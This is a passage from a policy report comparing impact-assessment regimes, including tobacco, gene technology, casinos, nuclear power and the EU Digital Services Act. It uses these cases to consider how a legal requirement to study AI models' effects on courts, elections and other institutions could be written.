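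The American investors brought a claim under the North American Free Trade Agreement. In 2015 a tribunal ruled in their favour by a majority and found that the panel had relied on a standard without giving the company fair notice of it. The tribunal later awarded the investors $7 million, a small part of what they had asked for. Local people may well have been right about what the quarry would do to their community, but the panel had no agreed definition of what it was protecting. An authority that rejected an AI model because it threatened "democratic values" would be open to the same complaint.

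### Tobacco and people who do not smoke

American tobacco law comes closest to judging a product by its effects on everyone. Since 2009, a company that wants to sell a new tobacco product has generally needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the product is substantially equivalent to an older one. The company conducts and pays for the studies. The FDA must refuse unless selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health" for the population as a whole, counting both users and non-users of tobacco. The agency must therefore weigh the chance that current users will quit against the chance that others will start.

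The result depends heavily on predictions about people's behaviour, which laboratory tests of a vape can't provide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smoking does 100 units of harm to each smoker over a lifetime and vaping does 20. If 1,000 smokers switch to a new vape, harm falls by 80,000 units. If 3,000 teenagers who would never have smoked take up vaping, harm rises by 60,000 units, and the product still does more good than harm. But if one in ten of those teenagers later moves on to cigarettes, harm rises by another 24,000 units, and the product does more harm than good.

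Companies had sold e-cigarettes for years before they had to apply to the FDA, so the agency seldom had to predict the effects without data. In a 2019 national survey, 27.5 per cent of high school students said they had recently vaped. The agency therefore refused most sweet and fruit flavours unless the maker could show that they helped adults quit cigarettes enough to outweigh their appeal to young people. In January 2025 it authorised twenty Zyn nicotine pouch products, relying on evidence that many adult users had switched from more harmful products and that fewer than 2 per cent of students used pouches.

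The FDA's power to refuse products has clearly changed what companies may legally sell. By the September 2020 deadline, companies had applied to sell more than six million products, most of them flavoured liquids. By July 2025 the FDA had authorised 39 e-cigarettes. Youth vaping also fell sharply, to 7.8 per cent of high school students in 2024, but it is hard to say how much of the decline came from the reviews, because over the same years Congress raised the smoking age to 21, schools closed for the pandemic and the market leader withdrew its most popular flavours.

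The process has also been slow and erratic. The FDA rejected Juul's e-cigarettes in June 2022, suspended the order within weeks and authorised the same products three years later. Makers of flavoured liquids complained that the agency had demanded different evidence from what it had told them they needed. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court sided mostly with the agency in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). In 2022 an expert panel of the Reagan-Udall Foundation, which the FDA's commissioner had asked to review the tobacco programme, found it too reactive and said it needed clearer priorities and standards. Shops kept selling unauthorised disposable vapes, many from China, which came to dominate the market, so the refusals held back companies that obeyed the law more than those that ignored it.

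An AI law could borrow the principle that a product's effects on people who never use it should count. A tenant who has never used a chatbot may wait longer for a hearing because other people use chatbots to file lawsuits. Tobacco's effects are easier to compare because health officials can eventually express most of them as illness and death. There is no common unit for comparing the tenant's delay with the benefit to people who could not otherwise have afforded to sue.

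### Norway's test of social benefit

Under Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993, the government may approve the release of a genetically modified organism only if the release poses no risk of harm to health or the environment. The government must also give considerable weight to whether the release benefits society and promotes sustainable development. The Act's stated purpose includes the ethical use of these organisms.

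The company seeking approval supplies the application and most of the data. A scientific committee then assesses the risks to health and the environment, and a separate public body, the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board, advises on benefit, sustainability and ethics. The board works from a list of questions about whether the product solves a problem for society, whether it is much better than products already on the market, and how it affects the distribution of wealth between rich and poor countries.

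These questions have led the board to raise objections that an ordinary safety review would miss. It has opposed importing crops designed to survive glufosinate, a weedkiller that Norway restricts because of its dangers to health. Norwegians might be able to eat the crops safely, but farm workers elsewhere would be handling a chemical that Norway considers too dangerous for its own workers. A study of an AI model could similarly examine whether the model benefits some countries while harming others.

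Norway has approved genetically modified carnations for import as cut flowers, but as of 2023 it had approved no modified crop for food, animal feed or farming. The social criteria do not fully explain this, because Norwegian farmers and food companies have shown little interest in such crops, and officials often had environmental objections as well. In *Inclusion and Implementation of Socio-Economic Considerations in GMO Regulations* (2016), Rosa Binimelis and Anne Ingeborg Myhr found that many countries with similar rules had little experience applying them and no standard method. A committee that reviewed the Norwegian law in 2023 was divided over how far to relax it for newer forms of gene editing.

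The Norwegian test works partly because Norwegians lose little from a refusal, since they can buy ordinary maize at much the same price. A government that refused a general-purpose AI model for lack of social benefit would deny people thousands of different uses, and it would have to decide which of them counted as social benefits.

### Casinos in Massachusetts

Massachusetts kept casino licensing separate from long-term research on casinos' effects. When the state legalised casinos in 2011, it created a gaming commission to choose among applicants, who had to submit studies of traffic, the local economy and the environment. A casino also needed the approval of local voters. In 2013 voters in West Springfield, Palmer, Milford and East Boston rejected proposed casinos, years before anyone knew how casinos would affect the state.

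The same law required the commission to maintain a research agenda on the social and economic effects of gambling. The commission awarded the main contract to the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2013 after a competition. The casinos' taxes and fees support the commission's research, but the companies don't choose the researchers or write the reports. By October 2024 the project had received $17.5 million, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette. That total is about 1.5 per cent of what the three casinos now win from gamblers in a year.

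Because the work began early, the researchers could survey residents and collect economic data before the casinos opened in 2015, 2018 and 2019. They also compared each host town with similar towns that had no casino within 25 miles. *Social and Economic Impacts of Casino Introduction to Massachusetts* (Williams, Volberg and colleagues, 2024) draws on 55 earlier reports and papers from the project.

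They found large economic gains and small social harms. The casinos employed between 4,400 and 5,000 people, although about three quarters of them had left other full-time jobs. The state received about $330 million in gambling tax in the 2023 financial year. Problem gambling, suicides, divorces and overall crime did not rise significantly, but traffic, drunk driving and some specific crimes increased. No social or economic measure moved in the same direction in all three host towns relative to the comparison towns.

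People with a gambling problem or at risk of one make up 9.9 per cent of the population. The researchers estimated that this group provided 90 per cent of casino revenue in 2021 and 2022, up from 74 per cent of residents' casino spending before any casinos opened in the state. A study that counted only problem gamblers would have missed this increase, because their number had stayed the same. The researchers recommended automatic warnings to gamblers who show risky behaviour, limits on cash machines and compulsory spending limits that players set in advance.

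The commission does not have to adopt these recommendations. The evidence came after the casinos opened, so no finding could have stopped them from opening, and closing them now would cost thousands of jobs. Massachusetts also legalised sports betting in 2022, two years before the summary report, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not apply to it. They expect sports and online betting to bring smaller economic benefits and probably a much greater risk of harm.

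### Nuclear power in Britain

The British government decides whether a kind of nuclear power is worth having separately from whether a given reactor is safe. Under rules adopted from European radiation law, nobody may introduce a new kind of activity that exposes people to radiation until a minister has found it *justified*. The minister compares its economic, social and other benefits with the harm it may do to health. The decision covers a class or type of practice, such as generating electricity with a particular reactor design, and does not depend on the site. The industry prepares the application at its own expense, and the minister consults the safety regulators and the public.

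The company must then persuade the Office for Nuclear Regulation that its safety case is good enough. The company has to reduce risks until reducing them further would cost grossly more than it was worth. The regulator charges the company for its time and can refuse a licence. The general benefits of nuclear power do not excuse a weak safety case. The companies' studies go to two different bodies, so engineers at the regulator never have to decide whether the country needs the electricity.

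In 2010 the energy secretary found two reactor designs justified, the European EPR and the American AP1000. The EPR's safety assessment lasted until the end of 2012 and the AP1000's until 2017. A Japanese design later passed both tests, but its developer, Hitachi, suspended the project in 2019 because it could not agree on financing. Ministers do not appear to have refused any of the large reactor designs put to them. The governments of the day had already decided to support new nuclear plants, so there was little doubt that they would approve the designs. The safety assessments, by contrast, led to changes, including the addition of a simpler backup to the EPR's control systems that does not depend on computers.

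Ministers can also be badly wrong about benefits. In 2001 they decided that a plant at Sellafield for making reactor fuel from recycled plutonium was justified. They left out the roughly £470 million that its state-owned operator had already spent on building it, reasoning that this money was gone whatever they decided. Environmental groups sued, but the Court of Appeal upheld the decision. The plant was designed to make 120 tonnes of fuel a year, but it made less than 20 tonnes in total before its owner announced in 2011 that it would close. Ignoring past spending was sound economics, but it meant that nobody seriously asked whether the plant was worth having until it was finished. A similar argument would favour almost any AI model that a regulator assessed after its developer had paid to train it.

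### The regimes compared with AI models

| Regime | Trigger | Who studies and who pays | Standard | Can it stop the project? | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US environmental review | Federal action that may significantly affect the environment | Agency, often with consultants whom the applicant pays | Adequate study of reasonably foreseeable environmental effects | No, though a court can delay it | Frequent changes to plans; rare changes of option; long delays in some cases |
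| Canadian impact assessment | Large project on a government list | Company, then a federal agency or panel; company bears much of the cost | Public interest, limited to federal matters | Yes | Too few completed cases; courts narrowed the power to refuse |
| US tobacco review | New tobacco product | Company, at its own expense; FDA reviews | Protection of public health, including non-users | Yes | Few e-cigarettes authorised; weak enforcement; inconsistent decisions |
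| Norwegian Gene Technology Act | Release of a genetically modified organism | Company supplies data; public bodies assess it | No risk of harm; weight on social benefit and sustainability | Yes | Almost no approvals; separate effect of the social criteria unclear |
| Massachusetts casinos | Casino licence, followed by continuing research | Applicants before licensing; university afterwards, with public money raised largely from casinos | Commission's and voters' judgment; no pass mark for the later research | Licence yes; later research no | Good evidence on effects; recommendations not binding |
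| British nuclear power | New type of radiation practice, then a particular plant | Company, at its own expense; minister and regulator judge separately | Benefits outweigh harm to health; risks as low as reasonably practicable | Yes, at either stage | Safety reviews changed designs; ministers approved large reactors |

Regimes that let officials refuse approval have had clearer effects than NEPA, but mostly where officials could compare the evidence with a fairly definite standard. British engineers could say what was wrong with a control system. The Canadian panel that relied on community values in the quarry case and the FDA staff who judged flavoured vapes had more trouble explaining to applicants what would have satisfied them. For AI models, officials could check whether a chatbot gives the correct voting deadline against a similarly definite standard, but in judging its effect on democracy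 they would face a difficulty like the quarry panel's.

A casino or a railway also has a fixed site, so researchers can record conditions there beforehand and find a similar place for comparison. A chatbot becomes available in every town on the same day, so its developer cannot compare matched towns as the Massachusetts study did. Governments could still collect baseline data early, as that study did.

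Other industries have time for assessment during construction that AI developers do not have. Massachusetts researchers had two years before the first casino opened and six before the last. The median American impact statement takes 2.2 years, even after improvement. Developers usually release a successor to a leading AI model sooner than that, so people would be using newer models by the time an agency finished its statement. The British practice of justifying a whole type of activity fits this pace better, since one decision can cover many plants. However, an authority would have to notice when a new model no longer fitted the type.

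Regulators can also treat a vape or a seed as a single product that stays the same after approval, whereas AI developers change their models after release. The FDA's experience with millions of applications shows that product-by-product review works badly in a market full of small variations. In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) argue for continuing assessment instead of a single check.

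The population surveys used in tobacco and gambling regulation would carry over well to AI if governments ran them. Tobacco and gambling officials know roughly whose behaviour they have to measure. The FDA can ask American teenagers each year what they vape, and Massachusetts can survey its residents about gambling. A general-purpose model has users in most countries and also affects people who don't use it. Its developer could hardly survey them all, but a national statistics office could ask its own citizens how they use chatbots to deal with courts, schools and elections.

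Massachusetts also had to consider its competitors, as AI developers do. Its residents had been able to gamble at casinos in Connecticut and Rhode Island since the early 1990s, and Williams and colleagues think this is probably why problem gambling did not increase when the state opened its own. If Massachusetts had refused every licence, many of its gamblers would have kept driving across the border.

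## What required assessments have done at online platforms and in AI research

Like AI models, online platforms change constantly and have users in most countries, so they are a closer comparison than casinos or railways. Since 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest platforms to assess every year how they affect elections and public debate. Facebook had already paid for human rights assessments of its business in particular countries. In AI research, a leading conference and a university have each tried to make scientists think about the social effects of their work. Any of these assessments can change what people write without changing what they do, so each effect needs its own evidence.

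### The yearly cycle under the Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess their systemic risks. The term is broader here than in the AI Act because the risk does not have to come from advanced capabilities. Quaritsch points out in *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* that the DSA has no general definition of the term but lists categories of risk, including "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Platforms must examine their own design, including the recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees. They must also assess these risks before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

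Article 35 requires a platform to reduce the risks it finds, using measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Article 37 requires a yearly outside audit, which *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) classes as a second-party audit because the platform commissions and pays the auditor. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the platform must publish a response, but it may reject the auditor's advice if it gives reasons. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, and gives a wider group of researchers a right to data that is publicly visible on the service.

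The first assessments were due in August 2023, but the public could not read the first reports until November 2024 because platforms publish the assessments together with the audits.

### What outside readers found

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* called the first reports a step forward because large platforms had never before had to explain how their services might add to systemic risks. But most companies wrote about harmful posts by users and said little about the design of their services. TikTok, for example, described a tool that lets teenagers and parents limit daily screen time, but neither TikTok nor its auditor considered whether it worked. Documents from American lawsuits later showed that TikTok's staff expected such tools to have little effect.

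Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) compares the first two rounds of companies' reports on elections and civic discourse. The two advocacy groups scored five companies from 1 to 5 on four benchmarks, such as whether the company examined its own design and whether outsiders could tell if its safeguards worked. No company scored above 3 on any benchmark. Meta scored 1 on the safeguards benchmark, and the other four scored 2. The companies listed many measures but gave no baseline figures or measured results, and they mostly blamed "bad actors" for the risks. The groups saw little improvement between rounds and warned that the reports could become a "compliance ritual". The scores are the groups' own judgments, but anyone can check whether the reports lack baseline figures and measured results.

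X did comparatively well in this grading. Liberties and EPD found its report clear and well organised, and thought it acknowledged more kinds of risk than most. But X was the only company whose auditor had given it negative opinions on its handling of systemic risk in the first round, so a company can evidently write one of the better reports while managing the risks badly.

Quaritsch compared the platforms' reports with what outsiders saw during three elections in Romania, Germany and Poland. The platforms claimed to have effective measures against most of the risks they had identified. In Romania, however, the intelligence services uncovered a campaign on TikTok with more than 25,000 accounts, some influencers did not disclose that they had been paid to promote a candidate, and political videos were labeled as entertainment. Quaritsch does not conclude that the platforms broke the law,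 because outsiders have only part of the data and nobody has defined how well a platform must protect an election. The digital rights group EFF found that TikTok's eight pages on elections covered misinformation but did not mention coordinated fake accounts, which were the subject of a Commission investigation.

### Auditors whom the platforms choose

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. According to Deloitte, the reports came to almost 3,000 pages. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read the opinions on Articles 34 and 35 in all 19 and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had matched each risk to a safeguard. They seldom asked whether the platform had identified the right risks.

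*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY, in its audit contract with Meta, agreed not to give opinions on what the law meant and left Meta to define ambiguous terms. EY also declined to give an opinion on the design of the algorithms it examined, although these largely determine what people read about an election.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, trace such problems to methods that come from financial auditing. An accountant can check that a company has an approval process for payments and expect it to work the same way next month, but a recommender system responds differently to each user and keeps changing. They cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to certain accounts, although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor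 who checked only that TikTok gives users an explanation would have found nothing wrong. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to run simulated users and record what the system shows them.

Most auditors withheld their opinions where the Commission was already investigating a platform. In the first round, this left AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok without a conclusion on their main systemic risk duties. FTI Consulting, which audited X, gave its opinions anyway, and some were negative. Among other failings, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affected the risks. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired BDO for the next round. BDO drew no conclusions on the duties under investigation.

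Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, report that the share of positive opinions across all audited duties rose from 72 to 79 per cent between the first two rounds, while the share of negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. They work for KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, and they regard the change as measurable progress. It may be, but the figures could also have shifted because the second round included four new services and one of the harshest auditors no longer audited its client.

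### What the Commission has enforced

The clearest case of a platform changing its plans came after it skipped a required risk assessment. In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that gave users points, exchangeable for vouchers, for watching videos and inviting friends. It had not first assessed the risks of this "Lite Rewards" programme. The Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme, and TikTok paused it two days later. That August TikTok made a binding promise to withdraw the programme from the EU. The Commission did not have to prove that the points were addictive, because it could show that TikTok had not done the assessment.

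Regulators can also fine a platform for a poor assessment. In July 2025 the Commission provisionally found that the shopping platform Temu had relied on general information about the industry instead of examining its own marketplace. Test purchases had shown that shoppers there were very likely to come across illegal products, such as unsafe baby toys. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million for its inadequate risk assessment, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). Fakti.bg's *EC* reports that on October 26 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct some of the violations within four months, under an independent audit. A month later the Commission provisionally found that Temu's safeguards were also inadequate, so it is not yet clear whether the fine has made shopping there safer.

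Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reported that fines under the DSA had reached €870 million by August 2026. The largest, €550 million, was against the marketplace AliExpress. X was fined €120 million for breaching transparency rules, including by refusing to give researchers data, and not for how it handled systemic risk. The Commission has opened cases about elections against X, TikTok and Meta, the oldest in December 2023, but according to Quaritsch it had published no decision on elections by early 2026. Political pressure may be one reason, since the Trump administration has threatened trade retaliation if the EU fines American platforms. Elections are also harder to assess than products, because an inspector can test a toy against a safety standard, but there is no similar standard for how a platform should treat candidates.

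### ChatGPT under the same law

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot subject to the strictest duties under the Digital Services Act. According to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. From then on, it must assess ChatGPT's systemic risks, including those to elections and fundamental rights.

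It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the rest of the chatbot might still count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission will have the power to investigate the functions behind the service.

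The DSA lists harm to media pluralism as a risk, so Vermeulen and Lemoine expect OpenAI to have to examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers. Under the DSA, OpenAI could not set this risk aside, as it probably could under the AI Act's code of practice. Outside researchers will also be able to request data from OpenAI. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

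These duties apply to a service that people already use, and OpenAI does not need anyone's approval to use a new model in ChatGPT. OpenAI would have to assess a new model before launch if it counted as a feature with a critical impact, but whether it would count is unsettled. Either way, on the timetable that the first platforms followed, OpenAI's first assessment would not become public until about spring 2028.

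### Facebook in Myanmar and India

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Soldiers and nationalists had used Facebook for years to stir up hatred against them. In 2018 BSR, a non-profit consultancy, carried out a human rights assessment that Facebook had commissioned. By then, the head of a UN investigation had said that social media had played a determining role.

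BSR interviewed about 60 people in Myanmar, and Facebook published the full report that November. The company conceded that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. BSR made specific recommendations, such as preparing for the 2020 election. In a 2021 paper for Harvard's Carr Center, Mark Latonero and Aaina Agarwal criticised the assessment for neglecting the algorithms that determined which posts people saw.

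Facebook changed its conduct in Myanmar. It went from two Burmese-speaking reviewers in early 2015 to about a hundred by the end of 2018, and it banned the army's commander in August 2018. But it had started hiring and imposed the ban under pressure from the UN, journalists and local organisations before BSR's report came out, so the assessment can explain only part of the change. An assessment done while Facebook was expanding in the country could have examined whether two people were enough to review posts from millions of users.

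For India, Meta hired the law firm Foley Hoag, which interviewed about 40 people from civil society, universities and the press. In July 2022 Meta published a summary of a few pages. In it, Meta acknowledged a risk that other people would use its platforms to spread hatred that incites violence, and said the lawyers had not investigated accusations of bias in its moderation. Meta said it was studying the recommendations but did not commit to carrying them out.

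Meta cited UN guidance that allows companies to withhold details for people's safety or for commercial reasons. Safety may be a real concern for interviewees who criticised powerful politicians. But Ratik Asokan of India Civil Watch International, who took part in the assessment, told Reuters that the summary looked like an attempt to whitewash the findings. Without the full report, outsiders can't tell what the lawyers advised or whether Meta acted on any of it.

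### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Authors could write that the requirement did not apply to their work. The organisers said reviewers would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

The rule produced statements in about 1,900 published papers. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed a sample in 2021 and found that the statements covered subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied widely in how specific they were. *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), by Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, collected all the statements and concluded that such a rule needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of what authors write.

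Neither study shows that a statement led anyone to change or abandon a project, and authors wrote the statements after finishing their research. NeurIPS had a separate ethics review that, unlike the statements, could affect publication. Specialists examined papers that other reviewers had flagged, and the organisers rejected a handful.

Many authors found the compulsory statement hard to write, particularly those working on abstract theory, and in 2021 the organisers replaced it with a checklist. The checklist included questions about matters such as reproducibility and about whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. Authors could answer no, which suited a paper proving a theorem about optimisation but also made it easier for a paper on face recognition to skip the subject.

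### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University asks similar questions before research begins, through an Ethics and Society Review that started in 2020 with a grant programme for AI research. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them, and a panel of academics from several disciplines reviews their answers. If the panel is not satisfied, it sends comments and the researchers revise their plans. The programme releases no money until the review is complete. A team predicting which patients will miss appointments, for instance, might have to explain how clinics will avoid using the predictions to turn away poorer patients.

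Michael Bernstein and colleagues created the review and evaluated its first year in *Ethics and society review* (2021). The panel considered 41 proposals and most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58 per cent said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

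This is better evidence of changed decisions than anything from NeurIPS, but only about 26 people answered the survey, so the true share could be from 37 to 77 per cent. Respondents were also describing a review run by colleagues at their own university, which might have made them generous. The evaluation did not establish whether researchers kept their promises once they had the money. The panel did not block any project outright, so it influenced projects by withholding the money until researchers had answered its comments.

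### Paperwork or a usable record

Critics of self-assessment think it mostly produces paperwork that a company can use to defend itself. The sociologist Lauren Edelman documented this in American employment law. After Congress banned discrimination, employers set up equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures, and judges gradually came to treat these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Platforms could use DSA audits in the same way. If a platform defines the terms, chooses the auditor and receives a positive opinion, it can cite that opinion when someone accuses it of neglecting a risk. An AI developer could do the same with a well-written study of its chatbot's effects on courts. On this view a weak requirement is worse than none, because it gives the company an extra defence.

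Defenders reply that a compulsory assessment creates a record that other people can use. The Commission could fine Temu for its assessment because Temu had to write one, and it could compare that assessment with the Commission's own test purchases. Holznagel criticizes the audits but found useful disclosures in them. Facebook, for example, had to reveal that it let users commit seven violations in a year before blocking them for 24 hours. Journalists can now look for patterns across companies and years. Scott and Jahangir built a searchable library of the assessments and audits for this purpose, which they describe in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026). Much of the evidence that the reports are poor also comes from the reports, whereas Meta's critics in India had only a summary.

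The DSA is also new, and civil society groups writing for the digital rights network EDRi treated the first round of reports as part of a "learning exercise" in which each report should improve on the last. This was fair to reports written without guidance, but Liberties and EPD's comparison suggests that platforms do not improve much through practice alone.

The defenders have the better argument where someone outside the company has independent evidence and the power to act on it, as with Temu. On elections, the critics have so far been closer to the truth. Platforms publish long reports that lack the figures needed to check them, and the Commission has been slow to say what it considers adequate. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) found that auditors had trouble verifying even the platforms' transparency practices, which are much simpler than the platforms' effects on public debate.

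### What went with real changes

| Case | Who reviewed it | When | What was at stake | Change in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA reports on elections | Auditor chosen by the platform | While the service was in use | Fines, but no decision on elections by early 2026 | Little evidence of any |
| TikTok Lite Rewards | Commission | Assessment due before launch | Suspension and fines | TikTok withdrew the programme from the EU |
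| Temu | Commission | While the service was in use | €200 million fine | Plan accepted; results unknown |
| Facebook in Myanmar | Consultancy hired by Facebook | After mass violence | Reputation | More reviewers and a ban on the army's commander, mostly under other pressure |
| Facebook in India | Law firm hired by Facebook | While the service was in use | Reputation | None disclosed |
| NeurIPS statements | Peer reviewers, who could not reject a paper over its statement alone | After the research | Almost nothing | None shown |
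| Stanford review | Academic panel | Before the grant | The grant | 58 per cent of respondents reported an influence on design |

TikTok Lite Rewards and the Stanford review are the clearest examples of change. In both, an outsider reviewed the plan or noticed that nobody had reviewed it, the assessment was due before the company or researcher was fully committed, and money depended on the result. These three features occurred together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Temu's case suggests that an outside authority and a large fine can force a response even after a product is in wide use, though it took the Commission years. X's treatment of FTI shows that an outside reviewer can do little alone if the company is free to ignore the findings and hire someone else.

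Both successes also involved fairly small sacrifices. TikTok gave up an extra feature that had been running for a few weeks in two countries, and the Stanford researchers adjusted projects they had not yet begun. None of the seven cases shows a company holding back its main product because of an assessment. A release condition might require an AI developer to do that after it has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model.

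## How a requirement could be written

A law that merely required developers to study their models' effects on society would leave most of the important decisions to them. They would probably choose the options that took the least effort, as platforms did in their reports on elections. Anyone drafting a requirement has to specify which effects count, what triggers a study, who conducts it, what data outsiders see, when the study happens and what follows from the results.

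### Which effects, and what triggers a study

A requirement is easier to enforce if it names effects that two people could measure and agree on. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews complaints that scaling policies are vague, narrow and hard for outsiders to verify. For example, readers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. Pistillo cites British government advice to define each threshold in testable terms, so that anyone looking at the same evidence would reach the same verdict on a model.

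"Harm to democratic values" would fail that test, while "the share of answers about voting that are wrong" would pass. The loss of skill in welfare offices could also pass if the rule included a way to measure it, such as a yearly exercise in which staff decide sample claims without AI.

The rule also has to specify whether benefits count. SCSP, an American think tank, includes them alongside harms in its guide for regulators, which has a category for "Social and Democratic Structures". In courts, for example, a complaint written with AI's help adds to the backlog, but it may also be one that a tenant could not have written alone.

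A study could begin when a model reaches a given capability or number of users, or when someone puts it to a new use, such as advising government officials. A capability trigger suits studies of persuasion, because a developer can compare a new model with its predecessor before release. It is a poor fit for studies of effects on courts, because models have been able to write a competent legal complaint for some time, and the strain on courts comes from the number of people who ask models for one.

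A trigger based on the number of users would detect that growth, and it would apply from the first day to a new model in an already popular chatbot. But it would miss models with public weights, because nobody can count their users. A trigger based on new uses would apply when a ministry signs a contract for an AI adviser, but not when its staff start using a public chatbot at work.

A rule could use all three triggers without demanding a full study of every update. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows one way to do this. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote it as a template that companies may copy, mainly to meet the EU's code of practice. METR does not present it as its own recommendation. Under the November version, a company runs quick tests at set points in development, such as after each later stage of training or before the model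 gets new tools. It does a full assessment before release and after any material change, and usually repeats it every six months for its most capable models.

A rule on societal effects could work similarly. The developer would run an automated test of the model's answers to election questions with each update, and would have to do a full study if the score, the number of users or the way people use the model changed substantially.

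### Who does the work, and who sees the data

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, the developer writes the case, an independent reviewer examines it, and someone else, such as the board or a regulator, makes the decision. For societal effects, the affected institution also has to contribute, because it has information the others lack. For example, only a court knows how long its hearings take. An authority should choose the reviewer, because a platform that chose its own auditor could replace one that criticized it.

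Some researchers also want reviewers to consider a *risk case*, which argues that the system is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities examined this method and rejected it. Their objection comes from engineering and may matter less when the dispute is partly political. If a developer claims that its chatbot will not burden the courts, a short reply from a judges' association would probably help whoever has to decide.

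Different readers need different data. The public could see monthly counts, by region, of conversations about voting or court proceedings. Approved researchers could read samples of anonymised conversations in a secure facility. The reviewer could also see failed tests and the company's forecasts. The company would have to withhold counts for very small groups, because a count showing a single question about eviction in one village might identify the tenant.

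Under METR's template, outside evaluators get access to a model's most capable versions, including some with few safeguards. This helps a biologist test whether the model can assist with a weapon, but a researcher who studies elections would learn more from usage data, such as how many people asked the chatbot about voting last week.

### Timing and consequences

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases that try to justify a system only at release. In older industries, engineers start the case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because its designers made careful decisions throughout development, and the final tests are only part of the argument. An AI developer could similarly decide during training that its chatbot should send voters to the official electoral website, and then test whether it does.

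For a societal study, the public body involved would ideally collect baseline figures a year before release. The developer would publish a draft while outsiders could still influence the plan, report usage figures a few months after launch, and repeat the main tests before each national election.

The consequences of a study can range from a duty to publish a plan to a ban on release. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with examples for a chatbot that helps people write court filings.

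| Consequence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan | The developer announces what it will count and from what date | The plan may be very modest |
| Publish findings | It reports how many users asked for help with complaints and how often the model invented a citation | Nobody has to act on them |
| Explain how it used the findings | It states what it changed and why it rejected any advice | A polite excuse may be enough |
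| Adopt safeguards | It checks every citation against a public database before showing it to the user | Someone has to judge whether the safeguard is good enough |
| Withhold release | It waits until an authority accepts the study | Weak evidence may delay a useful model |

The biggest step is from requiring developers to explain their findings to requiring them to adopt safeguards, because someone other than the developer must then decide what is adequate. A single rule can attach different consequences to different effects. Wrong voting dates are easy to measure and correct, so a legislature could reasonably require a safeguard against them, or even block release until the developer fixes them. The evidence on court workloads is much weaker, so a duty to publish and explain the findings would be more appropriate there.

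### What existing guidance offers

Drafters can borrow from three general guides to assessing AI systems. One is ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in May 2025. It covers effects on individuals, groups and society. It has clauses on timing, responsibilities, approval and thresholds for sensitive or restricted uses, as well as a list of harms and benefits and a template for the assessment. Its introduction mentions discrimination, environmental harm and job losses but not courts or elections. The 39-page standard costs 181 Swiss francs, which is inconvenient for citizens who want to check a developer's work against it.

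The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) goes into much more detail about institutions. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Under its method, assessors first research the system and its setting and identify the harms it might do. They use this research to answer "zero questions" about whether to build or use the system at all, including whether existing methods would do the job better and how much risk the AI would add. If the risks are significant, they assess how serious each possible harm is, how many people it would affect and for how long, whether it is reversible, and how likely it is. They consult affected people where appropriate and plan how to reduce the harm.

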